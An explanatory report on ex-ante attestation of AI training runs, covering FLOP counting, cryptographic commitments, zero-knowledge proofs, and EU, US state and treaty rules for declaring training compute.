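# Ex-ante attestation of AI training runs: committed limits on compute, steps and procedure

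## Background: training runs, compute counts and commitments

Ex-ante attestation is a proposed way to hold an AI developer to limits it set before training began. The developer (from here on, the trainer) publishes a short cryptographic value that commits it to a model design, starting weights, a dataset and a list of limits. During training, the trainer supplies proofs that the run is still within those limits, and an outside auditor checks the proofs without seeing the model or the data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) contains the fullest design, which nobody has built yet.

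Suppose a trainer announces that its next run will use fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications that take up nearly all of a training computer's time. EU law presumes that models above this number may pose systemic risk. An outsider has little evidence for checking the announcement, because the run will last months inside a private data centre, the trainer treats the design and the data as trade secrets, and a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs looks from outside much like a run of 2 × 10²⁵. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that enforcement currently rests on what trainers report about themselves. To do better, the outsider needs an exact definition of a run, a method for counting its operations, and a way to hold the trainer to statements about data that the trainer will not show.

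### The training step

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. A language model uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training changes the weights in many small steps. From one step to the next, a run carries the weights and the optimiser state, which for the usual methods is a set of running averages of past corrections. The optimiser state is by far the larger part. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a family of open Swiss language models, reports that a full saved state of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.2 terabytes, compared with 132 gigabytes without the optimiser state.

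One training step goes like this. The software draws a batch of examples from the dataset. In the forward pass it runs the batch through the layers and measures how far the model's predictions fall from the real text; this error is the loss. In the backward pass it works back through the layers and finds, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight (the gradient). The optimiser then combines the gradient with its stored averages and writes new weights. In symbols, with weights w, optimiser state s and batch B at step t:

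(wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = Update(wₜ, sₜ, gradient of the loss at wₜ on Bₜ)

So a run is a long chain of states, each computed from the previous state and a batch of data. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation of the same Swiss models, describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, with 16.8 million tokens per batch at full scale. If every batch had been that size, the run would have taken about 890,000 steps.

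The training regime is the kind of data and objective that the steps use. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it on smaller sets of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Real models go through several of these in a row. Xu and colleagues took the older Apertus weights through more pre-training, two rounds of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a last stage that fits the model to stated preferences. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers only the pre-training of dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

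### Counting from the model and from the hardware

For a dense model the count from the model is short. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it needs gradients both for the weights and for the values that pass between layers. That makes 6 in all, and the total is

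C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The developers' estimate in *Apertus* is 6.74 × 10²⁴, or 7% more. Gaps of this size are normal because the short formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in its context. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two methods for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the study counts only the active parameters.

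The other method starts from the machines:

C = chips × time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of theoretical peak throughput that the chips achieve, and Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. The main Apertus run took around 6 million GPU-hours, or 2.16 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, on chips with a nominal peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOPs per second. Each chip processed about 723 tokens per second at full scale. At 6 × 70 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, that is 3.04 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, or 31% of peak. Multiplying GPU-seconds, peak throughput and utilisation gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is close to the count from the model.

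The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the utilisation figure was itself calculated from the parameter count and the token rate. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the usual measure, model FLOPs utilisation, is calculated from the architecture and the measured throughput, not read from a counter on the chip. An outsider who can establish only the number of chips and the hours can therefore calculate only an upper limit on compute. For Apertus that limit is 2.1 × 10²⁵, about twice the EU threshold, so the run falls below the threshold only if utilisation stayed under 47%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods, and their worked hardware examples assume 50% utilisation, which would put Apertus above the threshold at 1.07 × 10²⁵.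 For small runs the upper limit is enough. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for national use, gives 7.1 × 10²³ for its larger model even at 100% utilisation, which shows that the run was under 10²⁵ without relying on the developer's utilisation figure.

The counts also differ in what they include. To save memory, trainers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. The chips do this work, but the count from the model leaves it out, and the European Commission lets providers leave it out too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% in steady running and 18% with the slow periods after restarts included, so multiplying the whole duration by the steady figure overstates the compute by about a sixth. Utilisation also varies between stages of training. The *Thomson* developers measured it stage by stage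 and got 2.2 times the total that a flat 30% would have given, mostly because of continued pre-training at 85% and a round of reinforcement learning at 56%. The 85% is so far above the usual range that they may have used "utilisation" for a different quantity. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts utilisation in its post-training stages well below 10%.

The pre-training formula of 6 FLOPs per parameter and token undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOPs per parameter and generated token for generation, 6 for the update, and another 2 if the method compares the model with a frozen earlier copy. The pre-training formula would therefore miss 25% of the work, or 40% if the method uses a frozen copy.

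Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most, even where some of the inputs are guesses. The European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. These differences matter little for a trainer at a tenth of the limit, but if a trainer plans to finish just under it, a promise of "fewer than 10²⁵" is ambiguous unless the trainer specifies which count it means. Ex-ante attestation uses the count from the model because the FLOPs of each step follow from the committed design. A trainer can also calculate this count from the plan alone, whereas estimating the hardware count in advance requires a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count for regulators, however, because it is simple, works for any training technique and keeps the model design private.

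### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file.

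A trainer who publishes the hash of a file commits to that file. The commitment is binding, meaning the trainer cannot later produce a different file with the same hash. To open the commitment, the trainer reveals the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

Commitments should often also be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the content before the opening. A bare hash is hiding only when the content is hard to guess. If a file contains only "max_steps = 900000", an outsider can hash plausible numbers until one matches. The standard remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing and keep it secret until the opening. The numerical limits in an ex-ante attestation are public anyway, so commitments to them only need to be binding, while commitments to the model design and the data need to be both binding and hiding.

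Opening a whole dataset to check one document would defeat the purpose, and this is where Merkle trees come in. Take four pieces of data, d1 to d4, and write H for the hash function and ∥ for joining two strings end to end. The trainer computes

- h1 = H(d1), h2 = H(d2), h3 = H(d3), h4 = H(d4)
- h12 = H(h1 ∥ h2), h34 = H(h3 ∥ h4)
- root = H(h12 ∥ h34)

and publishes only the root. Later the auditor asks for the third piece. The trainer sends d3 together with h4 and h12. The auditor hashes d3 to get h3, joins it with h4 and hashes again to get h34, joins h12 with that, hashes once more and compares the result with the published root. If the trainer had swapped d3 for something else, h3 would be different, and so would everything above it. The short list (h4, h12) is the opening of d3. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one hash to it, so 30 hashes are enough for about a billion leaves,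 which is the depth that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for the largest arrays of numbers inside a model.

An opening still reveals d3. It can also reveal the neighbouring value d4, because the auditor now holds its hash, h4. Many numbers in a training run have only 16 bits, so if d4 is one of them, an auditor can hash all 65,536 possible values and see which one matches h4. A trainer who wants to keep the weights secret therefore cannot hand over such openings in the clear.

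### Zero-knowledge proofs and the zkVM

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince the auditor that a statement about private data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A typical proof would show that the trainer holds a file with hash h, and that one training step of the model described in the file takes at most F operations. The auditor sees h, F and the proof, while the file stays with the trainer. If the statement is false, the trainer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes, a property called soundness.

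In the family of proofs relevant here, the prover, roughly speaking, writes the computation as a very long list of small equations, one or more for each elementary operation, and commits to all the intermediate values in an encoded form. The encoding spreads any single error over the whole, so a few random checks find it with near certainty. The drawback is the length of the list. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 equations for one multiplication and addition, which a GPU performs as a single operation, and a large run contains more than 10²⁴ of these operations.

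In older proof systems, specialists had to write new equations for each computation. A zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine) contains the equations for a general-purpose processor, so a programmer can write an ordinary program, run it on private input, and get a proof that the program produced the output. In the attestation design, this program checks training records. The program is public and the same for every model, and the trainer supplies the specification of the training step as private input.

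When the auditor picks a step, the trainer's own GPUs rerun it outside the zkVM and pass the intermediate numbers in as unproven hints. The checker then uses Merkle openings inside the proof to verify that the hints match the roots the trainer published during the run, and recalculates a random selection of the results. It never repeats the training itself, which would take far too much compute. The openings never leave the zkVM, which solves the problem with the 65,536 values. The final proof is about 200 kilobytes. It covers only the committed data, so it would not show whether the trainer ran something different on a second cluster.

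### Before, during and after the run

"This run will use fewer than 10²⁵ FLOPs" is a claim about the future, so no proof can guarantee it in advance. Publishing a commitment to it fixes the limit and the plan behind it, and an auditor who knew the plan could check that the two are consistent. With the Apertus figures, a step of 16.8 million tokens takes about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the limit allows about 1.4 million steps, and a plan for 890,000 steps would stay under it. The trainer can prove some claims about the dataset's contents as soon as a commitment to the dataset exists, but showing that the run uses that dataset requires later proofs.

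During the run, the claim becomes the condition that the total so far must not exceed the limit at any step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this condition a running invariant, and it is what makes their scheme more than a signed promise.

A trainer can prove what happened in a run after it ends, for example that the total compute was 6.7 × 10²⁴, without having promised anything beforehand. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design in which chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory and the trainer keeps a transcript of the data, settings and intermediate states. Inspectors later check whether training according to the transcript would have produced those snapshots. Even with such a check, a trainer who finishes at 1.2 × 10²⁵ can still dispute which parts of the work should count. The European Commission, for instance, counts the compute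 used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the trainer discarded, but excludes failed experiments. Fixing a limit and its counting rule beforehand prevents most of these disputes, but it also leaves less room for honest changes of plan.

### Detecting a breach and preventing one

Under ex-ante attestation, a trainer that exceeds a committed bound cannot produce a valid proof, but its chips can keep running. Attestation therefore makes a violation detectable, while preventing one would require a mechanism that stops the hardware at the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that a trainer "cannot exceed a committed bound" without breaking the proof system, which is too strong if read literally.

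How much it matters whether a system prevents violations or only detects them depends on the trainer. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", who would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Against such a trainer, a high chance of detection works nearly as well as prevention. If a trainer is prepared to be caught, such as a state that has decided the model is worth the consequences, detection puts no technical obstacle in its way but does warn the other side. An early warning is more useful because a government can still try to stop a run in progress. Once the run is over, the weights exist and, as Shavit notes, people can copy them without anyone noticing.

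## Declaring compute under law and treaty

A government that wants early warning of a large training run can require the trainer to declare it, and can punish false declarations. The EU has had such a rule since August 2025. There is a good case for going no further, because the rule already applies, while ex-ante attestation has not been put into practice. Declaration also needs no new technology, because trainers already have the figures. Erben and colleagues point out that any major developer keeps careful accounts of how much compute it uses and how efficiently, because compute is so expensive.

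The legal duty also falls on the company, so it covers training on any cluster, which a proof about one committed run does not. It extends to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and methods not yet invented. A declaration is itself a commitment, because once an official holds a dated letter stating a figure, the trainer cannot deny having sent it. Publishing a hash instead would add secrecy, but this matters only if the trainer wants to hide its plans even from the regulator, since EU law already obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets.

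### What EU law requires before a run

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs has "high-impact capabilities". The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Crossing the threshold only triggers these duties, and the Act does not limit how much compute a trainer may use.

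Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The regulation amended no articles between 50 and 56, so it changed neither the threshold nor the duty to notify.

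The word "known" in Article 52 is hard to interpret. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission reasons that companies allocate compute well in advance and should therefore estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the provider notifies the Commission of the figure, to two significant digits, and explains how it was estimated. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, the provider does not need to notify the Commission, but it should track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

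Erben and colleagues tried to date more exactly when a trainer knows how much compute a run will use. Trainers plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead, but those plans show the most compute they could use and little about what they will use. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before the start give much better estimates. Between two weeks and a few days before the start, the trainer settles the configuration and commits the chips, and the study would have the duty to notify begin then. Its summary gives three to four weeks for roughly the same decision, which shows how little outsiders know about the process. Because Article 52 allows two weeks to notify, a trainer that settles its plans three days before the start could notify as late as the eleventh day of the run.

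They would also have the first notice include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the architecture and dataset size, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timeline with milestones. An official could later compare this plan with what happened. The Commission's list includes only the compute figure and the method.

### What the EU count includes

The general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes both pre-training and fine-tuning. If a trainer merges several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those models or weights counts too. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

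The Commission lets providers exclude compute used for evaluations, for training auxiliary models such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning, and for training a larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate. They can also exclude compute used for research that helps only through what the staff learned from it. The Commission does not list full-size runs that fail. If the trainer discards the weights and starts again, the failed run would seem to fall under the exclusion for research. If the trainer resumes from a saved state, the steps up to that state count because they helped produce the final weights.

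Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, can add substantially to the total. Suppose the trainer of a model like the 70-billion-parameter Apertus had another model of the same size generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best one trillion. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, generating them takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which adds 22% to Apertus's 6.3 × 10²⁴. A trainer that keeps the data private has to count all of this compute, including the compute used for the nine trillion discarded tokens, but one that publishes the data apparently need not count any of it, although the model is the same.

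The Commission's 30% margin applies to the reported figure, and the provider judges whether its own estimate meets it. An estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ can therefore describe a run of up to 1.04 × 10²⁵. To be sure of staying under the threshold, a trainer needs an estimate below about 7.7 × 10²⁴. Providers must write down their assumptions and uncertainties, so an official who asks can at least see how they reached the figure.

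### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law applies to anyone who has begun to train such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, so a company can come under it on the first day of a run if it plans to use that much.

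SB 53 does not, however, require the company to tell anyone how much compute it plans to use. Its safety duties require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The statute has no error margin and no rules on synthetic data or failed runs. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers or breaches.

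New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The state later amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states use the compute figure to determine who has to follow the safety rules, but neither law requires a declaration of compute that somebody could check against the run.

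### A treaty that bans large runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes much stricter rules. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like present methods. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs would need the coalition's approval, and its officials would monitor them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

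The proposal sets these limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and because better algorithms let trainers get more out of the same compute each year. Apertus used more than six times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would be illegal as new runs. All three models fall below the EU's threshold. The larger *Thomson* model, which used at most 7.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, would need approval.

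In the middle band, a trainer needs permission before it starts, which EU law does not require of anyone. The authority can refuse permission or insist on a smaller run. Here too, the trainer would presumably have to begin by declaring how much compute it wanted.

Scher and colleagues assume that the parties distrust each other and will want to verify compliance for themselves rather than rely on declarations. The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence services, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have constant physical access. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOPs, the threshold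 for approval, and four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule within weeks but could hardly break the ban.

A trainer who truthfully declares a large run to the Commission has to do more testing and paperwork. Under the MIRI agreement, the same trainer would not be allowed to do the run, and so would have more reason to lie. A declaration that is good enough for the EU's purpose could therefore be useless for enforcing a ban. The MIRI researchers concede that the political will for a ban does not yet exist.

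### Estimates that the trainer can revise

Under the EU rules, a trainer that estimates a run will use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs does not commit to that figure or report it to the Commission. If the model is still improving when the planned data run out, the trainer may continue past 10²⁵ FLOPs, provided it notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass that level. A trainer that has already notified the Commission of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs may finish at 6 × 10²⁵ and update its documentation.

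Letting a trainer revise its estimate is sensible in a law meant to identify models that need extra scrutiny, because plans can honestly change. It works badly when someone else is relying on the number. A rival company or state that has held back its own run in return for a limit learns from the revision only that the limit is gone. An honest revision also looks the same as a dishonest forecast. If the trainer meant to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP all along and claimed to discover this in the third month, only its internal plans would show the difference.

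The duty is also limited to models on the EU market, so it does not cover everything a company does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends it to models that a company uses internally, if they are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that stays in the research department seems not to be covered. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

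The Commission's AI Office checks the figures and can demand documents, evaluate the model and order corrective measures. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report two compute counts, one from the model and one from the hardware, so that officials can compare them. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The comparison would catch careless mistakes, but they concede that it would not detect fraud, because the trainer supplies the inputs to both counts.

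A trainer could easily pass with false figures. Suppose it has used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs at 44% utilisation. It reports its chips and hours truthfully but gives the utilisation as 21%, which is within the usual range, so the hardware count drops to 9.5 × 10²⁴. It then reports a little less than half of its training tokens, which lowers the count from the model to the same figure. Officials could estimate the chip-hours independently from electricity consumption, but this would not expose the false figures, because the trainer reported the chip-hours truthfully.

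Cloud companies could supply evidence that does not come from the trainer. Their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues note that these records mostly give an upper limit on the compute, that a trainer can split its work between several clouds, and that some trainers belong to the same company as their cloud. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission's legal right to the records is unclear. Officials could also look for models that perform too well for their declared compute. Because a new training method could also explain such performance, this check can help officials decide where to look but cannot prove that a report is false.

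### Whether penalties deter false reports

Defenders of declaration can answer that the law seldom relies on catching a lie from the figures alone. Companies could also falsify their tax returns, but they mostly don't, because too many people would know and the penalties are heavy. In the invented case, the engineers know the real utilisation, the data team knows how many tokens went in, and somebody has to write the false documentation, so any of them could reveal the lie. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of it, although Erben and colleagues leave open whether that protection is sufficient.

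Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion the maximum is €1.5 billion, so even a one-in-ten chance of discovery would put the expected loss at €150 million. By understating its compute, the company would avoid evaluations, incident reports and security measures, many of which a careful developer would want anyway. A company known to be far above 10²⁵ FLOP has even less reason to understate its figure, because doing so would not release it from any duty. For the EU's present purpose, this seems to me a convincing answer to the worry about false declarations.

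The 2026 amendments also make inspection a more serious threat. They let the AI Office enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and Digital Policy Alert dates these powers to 2 August 2026. The amendments grant them for supervising certain AI systems, chiefly products that a company builds on its own model, and not for enforcing the duties on models, which include the compute notification. An inspection of a chatbot might still turn up training records. The powers also stop at the EU's borders, so inspectors could often read a company's records but not visit the training cluster.

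Deterrence works less well against a change of plan than against a false report. A whistleblower can expose a false report, but a trainer who openly raises its compute estimate has not lied. The Commission could fine the trainer for notifying late, but not for using more compute than it first expected. To punish that, a law would need to make the estimate a limit and specify which changes the trainer may make.

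It is weaker still if the trainer is a state, or a company acting for one. Such a trainer does not need to fear a fine from its own government, and an employee who talks may go to prison. The MIRI proposal therefore adds intelligence services and resident inspectors to whistleblowers. Inspectors with enough access could settle most doubts about a run, but they might also learn how a rival builds its models. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

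## The genesis commitment and the genesis proof

A cryptographic proof could prevent that leak, because inspectors would check a statement about the run without seeing the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the history of arms control to argue for such proofs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors account for nuclear material, visit sites and take environmental samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on industry declarations and routine inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime. They conclude that the credibility of a promise usually depends on the checks that states negotiate alongside it, and that a way to check training must exist before negotiations begin.

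The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases fits this argument less well. It began in 1987 with states reporting on themselves, and the parties added a procedure for non-compliance only in 1992. But atmospheric scientists could measure the gases independently. The nearest equivalent for training is electricity use, which can be used to estimate chip-hours but not FLOPs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds confidentiality to the requirements, arguing that trusted, visible and confidential ways to verify claims about frontier AI could reduce the danger of an arms race.

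Special chips could also do the checking, but a few firms own the designs, and a state that distrusts a rival is unlikely to trust the rival's chipmaker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also estimate that new verification chips would take six to ten years to design, make, certify and install, compared with about three years for a deployable proof of concept of their own scheme. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about hardware. It judges that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they tried seriously, for example with narrow-purpose devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility for private computations.

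The proof-based design needs its own hardware, an independent device called the network anchor that hashes the traffic between the trainer's machines. The long-term plan is an open device that the auditor owns, but it has yet to be built. The interim version runs on a programmable network card and depends on the card maker's firmware and keys, so early users would still have to trust that vendor.

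### The four parts of the commitment

Before training starts, the trainer publishes one value, the genesis commitment:

h = H( H(arch_spec) ∥ R(W₀) ∥ R(dataset) ∥ H(ex_ante_claims) )

As before, H is the hash function and ∥ joins values together. R(·) is the Merkle root of a large set of values. The trainer has to publish the four inner values as well as h, so that anyone can hash them together and compare the result with h, and a later proof can refer to one part without opening the others. An implementation also has to fix the order of the parts, because the paper puts the weights before the dataset in one formula and after it in another, and the two orders give different values of h.

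**The training specification.** The file arch_spec is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. The trainer keeps the file private and publishes only its hash. The trainer cannot later add a layer under the same h. It can publish a new commitment, but everyone would see that it had done so.

The hash must also hide the file, but the formula includes no random string for this purpose. The random seeds in the specification can hide it if they are long and secret. If they are short or conventional, someone could guess the design and check the guess against the hash.

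R(W₀) is the Merkle root of the initial weights, the numbers from which training starts, of which the larger Apertus model has about 70 billion. The weights stay private, and a proof about one layer needs to open only that layer's part of the tree.

R(dataset) fixes the training examples and their positions, and the trainer can prove that a given example sits at a given position without revealing the example's content. If the engineers find better documents halfway through the run, they cannot add them under the old h.

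The last part, the **claims**, lists the limits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give max_total_flops, max_steps, training_regime and data_filter_hash as example entries. The data_filter_hash entry would identify a public filter for the data. Hashing these public values ties them to one plan, so the trainer cannot raise a limit under the same h or attach the old limits to a different model.

The paper also lets a trainer keep the list private until someone asks for it. The trainer would then need to add a random string to the list before hashing it. Opening a plain hash reveals the whole file, so disclosing one limit while keeping the others private would require a Merkle tree or a separate proof.

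Hashing does not check the claims against the plan. A trainer could promise to stay below 10²⁵ FLOPs but commit to a model and schedule that need twice as much, and h would look normal. The contradiction would be detected only when the running count in the step proofs reached the limit.

### What the specification has to fix

The auditor can hold a trainer to a training step only if the description allows exactly one result. A research paper's description ("a transformer with 80 layers, trained with AdamW") leaves far too much open. The specification therefore has these fields:

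| Field | What it fixes | What could differ without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, embedding, output head | Every operation and its dimensions, forward and backward | The model itself and the FLOPs per step |
| Optimiser | The rule that turns gradients into new weights | The new weights, even with identical gradients |
| Precision | Number formats, rounding, chip type, versions of key software | The last bits of almost every result |
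| Accumulation order | The order in which a chip adds up products | The rounding of each sum |
| Communication | What the machines exchange, and the order in which they add gradients | The rounding of sums across machines |
| Parallelism | How the trainer splits the model and batch among chips | Which partial sums exist and what crosses the network |
| Data loading | Batch size and the rule for drawing batches from the dataset | Which examples the model sees at a step |
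| Random seeds | Shuffling, and dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network) | The batch and the active parts of the network |
| Commitment points | Which intermediate results the trainer must hash | Which values the auditor can check later |

Accumulation order can change the result. Chips typically add in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. In this format 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice leaves the number unchanged. Adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. One entry of a matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B can be a sum of 16,384 products, and a training step has very many such entries, so a checker that added in a different order from the GPU would reject honest work.

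The checker rejects any operation outside the specification's fixed vocabulary. Engineers write their training code in PyTorch or JAX, so they need a converter to turn it into a specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this converter among their open problems. They argue that a faulty converter would make an honest trainer's proof fail but would never make a dishonest trainer's proof pass, because the checker compares the results with the committed specification and does not use the code. An honest trainer would discover the fault when the genesis proof failed, before paying for the run.

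The specification describes only one step and does not include the number of steps. The formal appendix to the design treats the length of the run and the training schedule as public parameters, but its formula for the commitment omits them. A trainer who wanted to be held to an exact schedule would have to include it in the claims.

### A public checker for a private specification

Keeping the specification private is a change from earlier proofs of training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the public proof or the verification algorithm essentially encodes it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are also responding to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which lists the loss of confidentiality for the model's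 architecture among the drawbacks of zero-knowledge proofs.

Their solution is to run the general checking program in the zkVM. The program reads the specification as private input, hashes it, and compares the result with the published hash. It then calls a precompile for each listed operation. A precompile is a block of equations, built into the zkVM, for one kind of operation, such as a multiplication followed by an addition.

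The auditor still has to trust the checker program, eight precompiles and the zkVM's proof system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge systems, found that no zkVM has been formally verified end to end, that is, mathematically proved to meet its specification as a whole. Most existing precompiles have not been formally verified either, and one missing equation in a precompile can let a trainer prove a false result. Anyone can inspect the checker's code, but few people could find such a mistake.

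One of the design's authors is now working on the theory behind cheaper protocols, starting with compute limits for pre-training, and a separate team is to build prototypes. The project's funding page, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), lists the most likely failure as finding only protocols that are either robust but too expensive or affordable but open to attack.

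### The genesis proof

Publishing h proves very little. A trainer could commit to a specification that its cluster never runs, or publish a random string with no files behind it, since outsiders cannot tell a random string from a hash. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call an untested commitment "a signed declaration of intent". The genesis proof is a test of the commitment on one real training step:

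1. The trainer publishes h and its four parts.
2. The auditor draws random positions in the dataset and sends them to the trainer.
3. The trainer takes the examples at those positions and runs one full step from W₀: forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update. It hashes the intermediate results and the new weights W₁.
4. The auditor picks random entries of the intermediate results for checking.
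5. The trainer produces a zero-knowledge proof that each example sits at its claimed position in the committed dataset, that the step followed the specification, and that W₁ is the first link of the hash chain, the public record to which each later step adds an entry.

The evidence that a training run followed the specification comes from sampling. The checker recalculates 4,605 entries of each ordinary matrix product, which will almost certainly reveal an error if 1% of the entries are wrong. For attention, where each entry takes much more computation to check, the designers plan to sample 500.

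The auditor must choose the positions after the trainer has published h, because the trainer can then no longer move documents to the chosen positions without breaking the commitment. If the trainer knew beforehand that the auditor would ask for positions 17, 402 and 9,881, it could put three ordinary documents there and fill the rest of the tree with random strings, without having a dataset. It could also prepare the one step it needed and never set up the software for the others.

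Because the auditor picks positions at random, a trainer with an incomplete dataset risks being caught. If the trainer lacks the documents for a share g of the positions, all b of the auditor's picks land on documents it has with probability (1 − g)ᵇ. With 128 picks, that probability is about 0.14% if 5% of the documents are missing, and 28% if only 1% are missing. One small batch is therefore good evidence that a dataset exists but weak evidence that it is complete.

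The order of events in step 4 matters for the same reason. A trainer who knew which entries the auditor would check could calculate those correctly and invent the others.

The trainer may choose a small batch, such as 128 examples, to reduce the computation needed for the proof. The designers estimate that proving a full-size step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, and they argue that a small batch still runs every part of the code. But a small batch changes the dimensions of the matrix products, which the specification fixes, so the trainer would need a variant of the specification for the genesis step. GPU software also sometimes adds numbers in a different order when the dimensions change.

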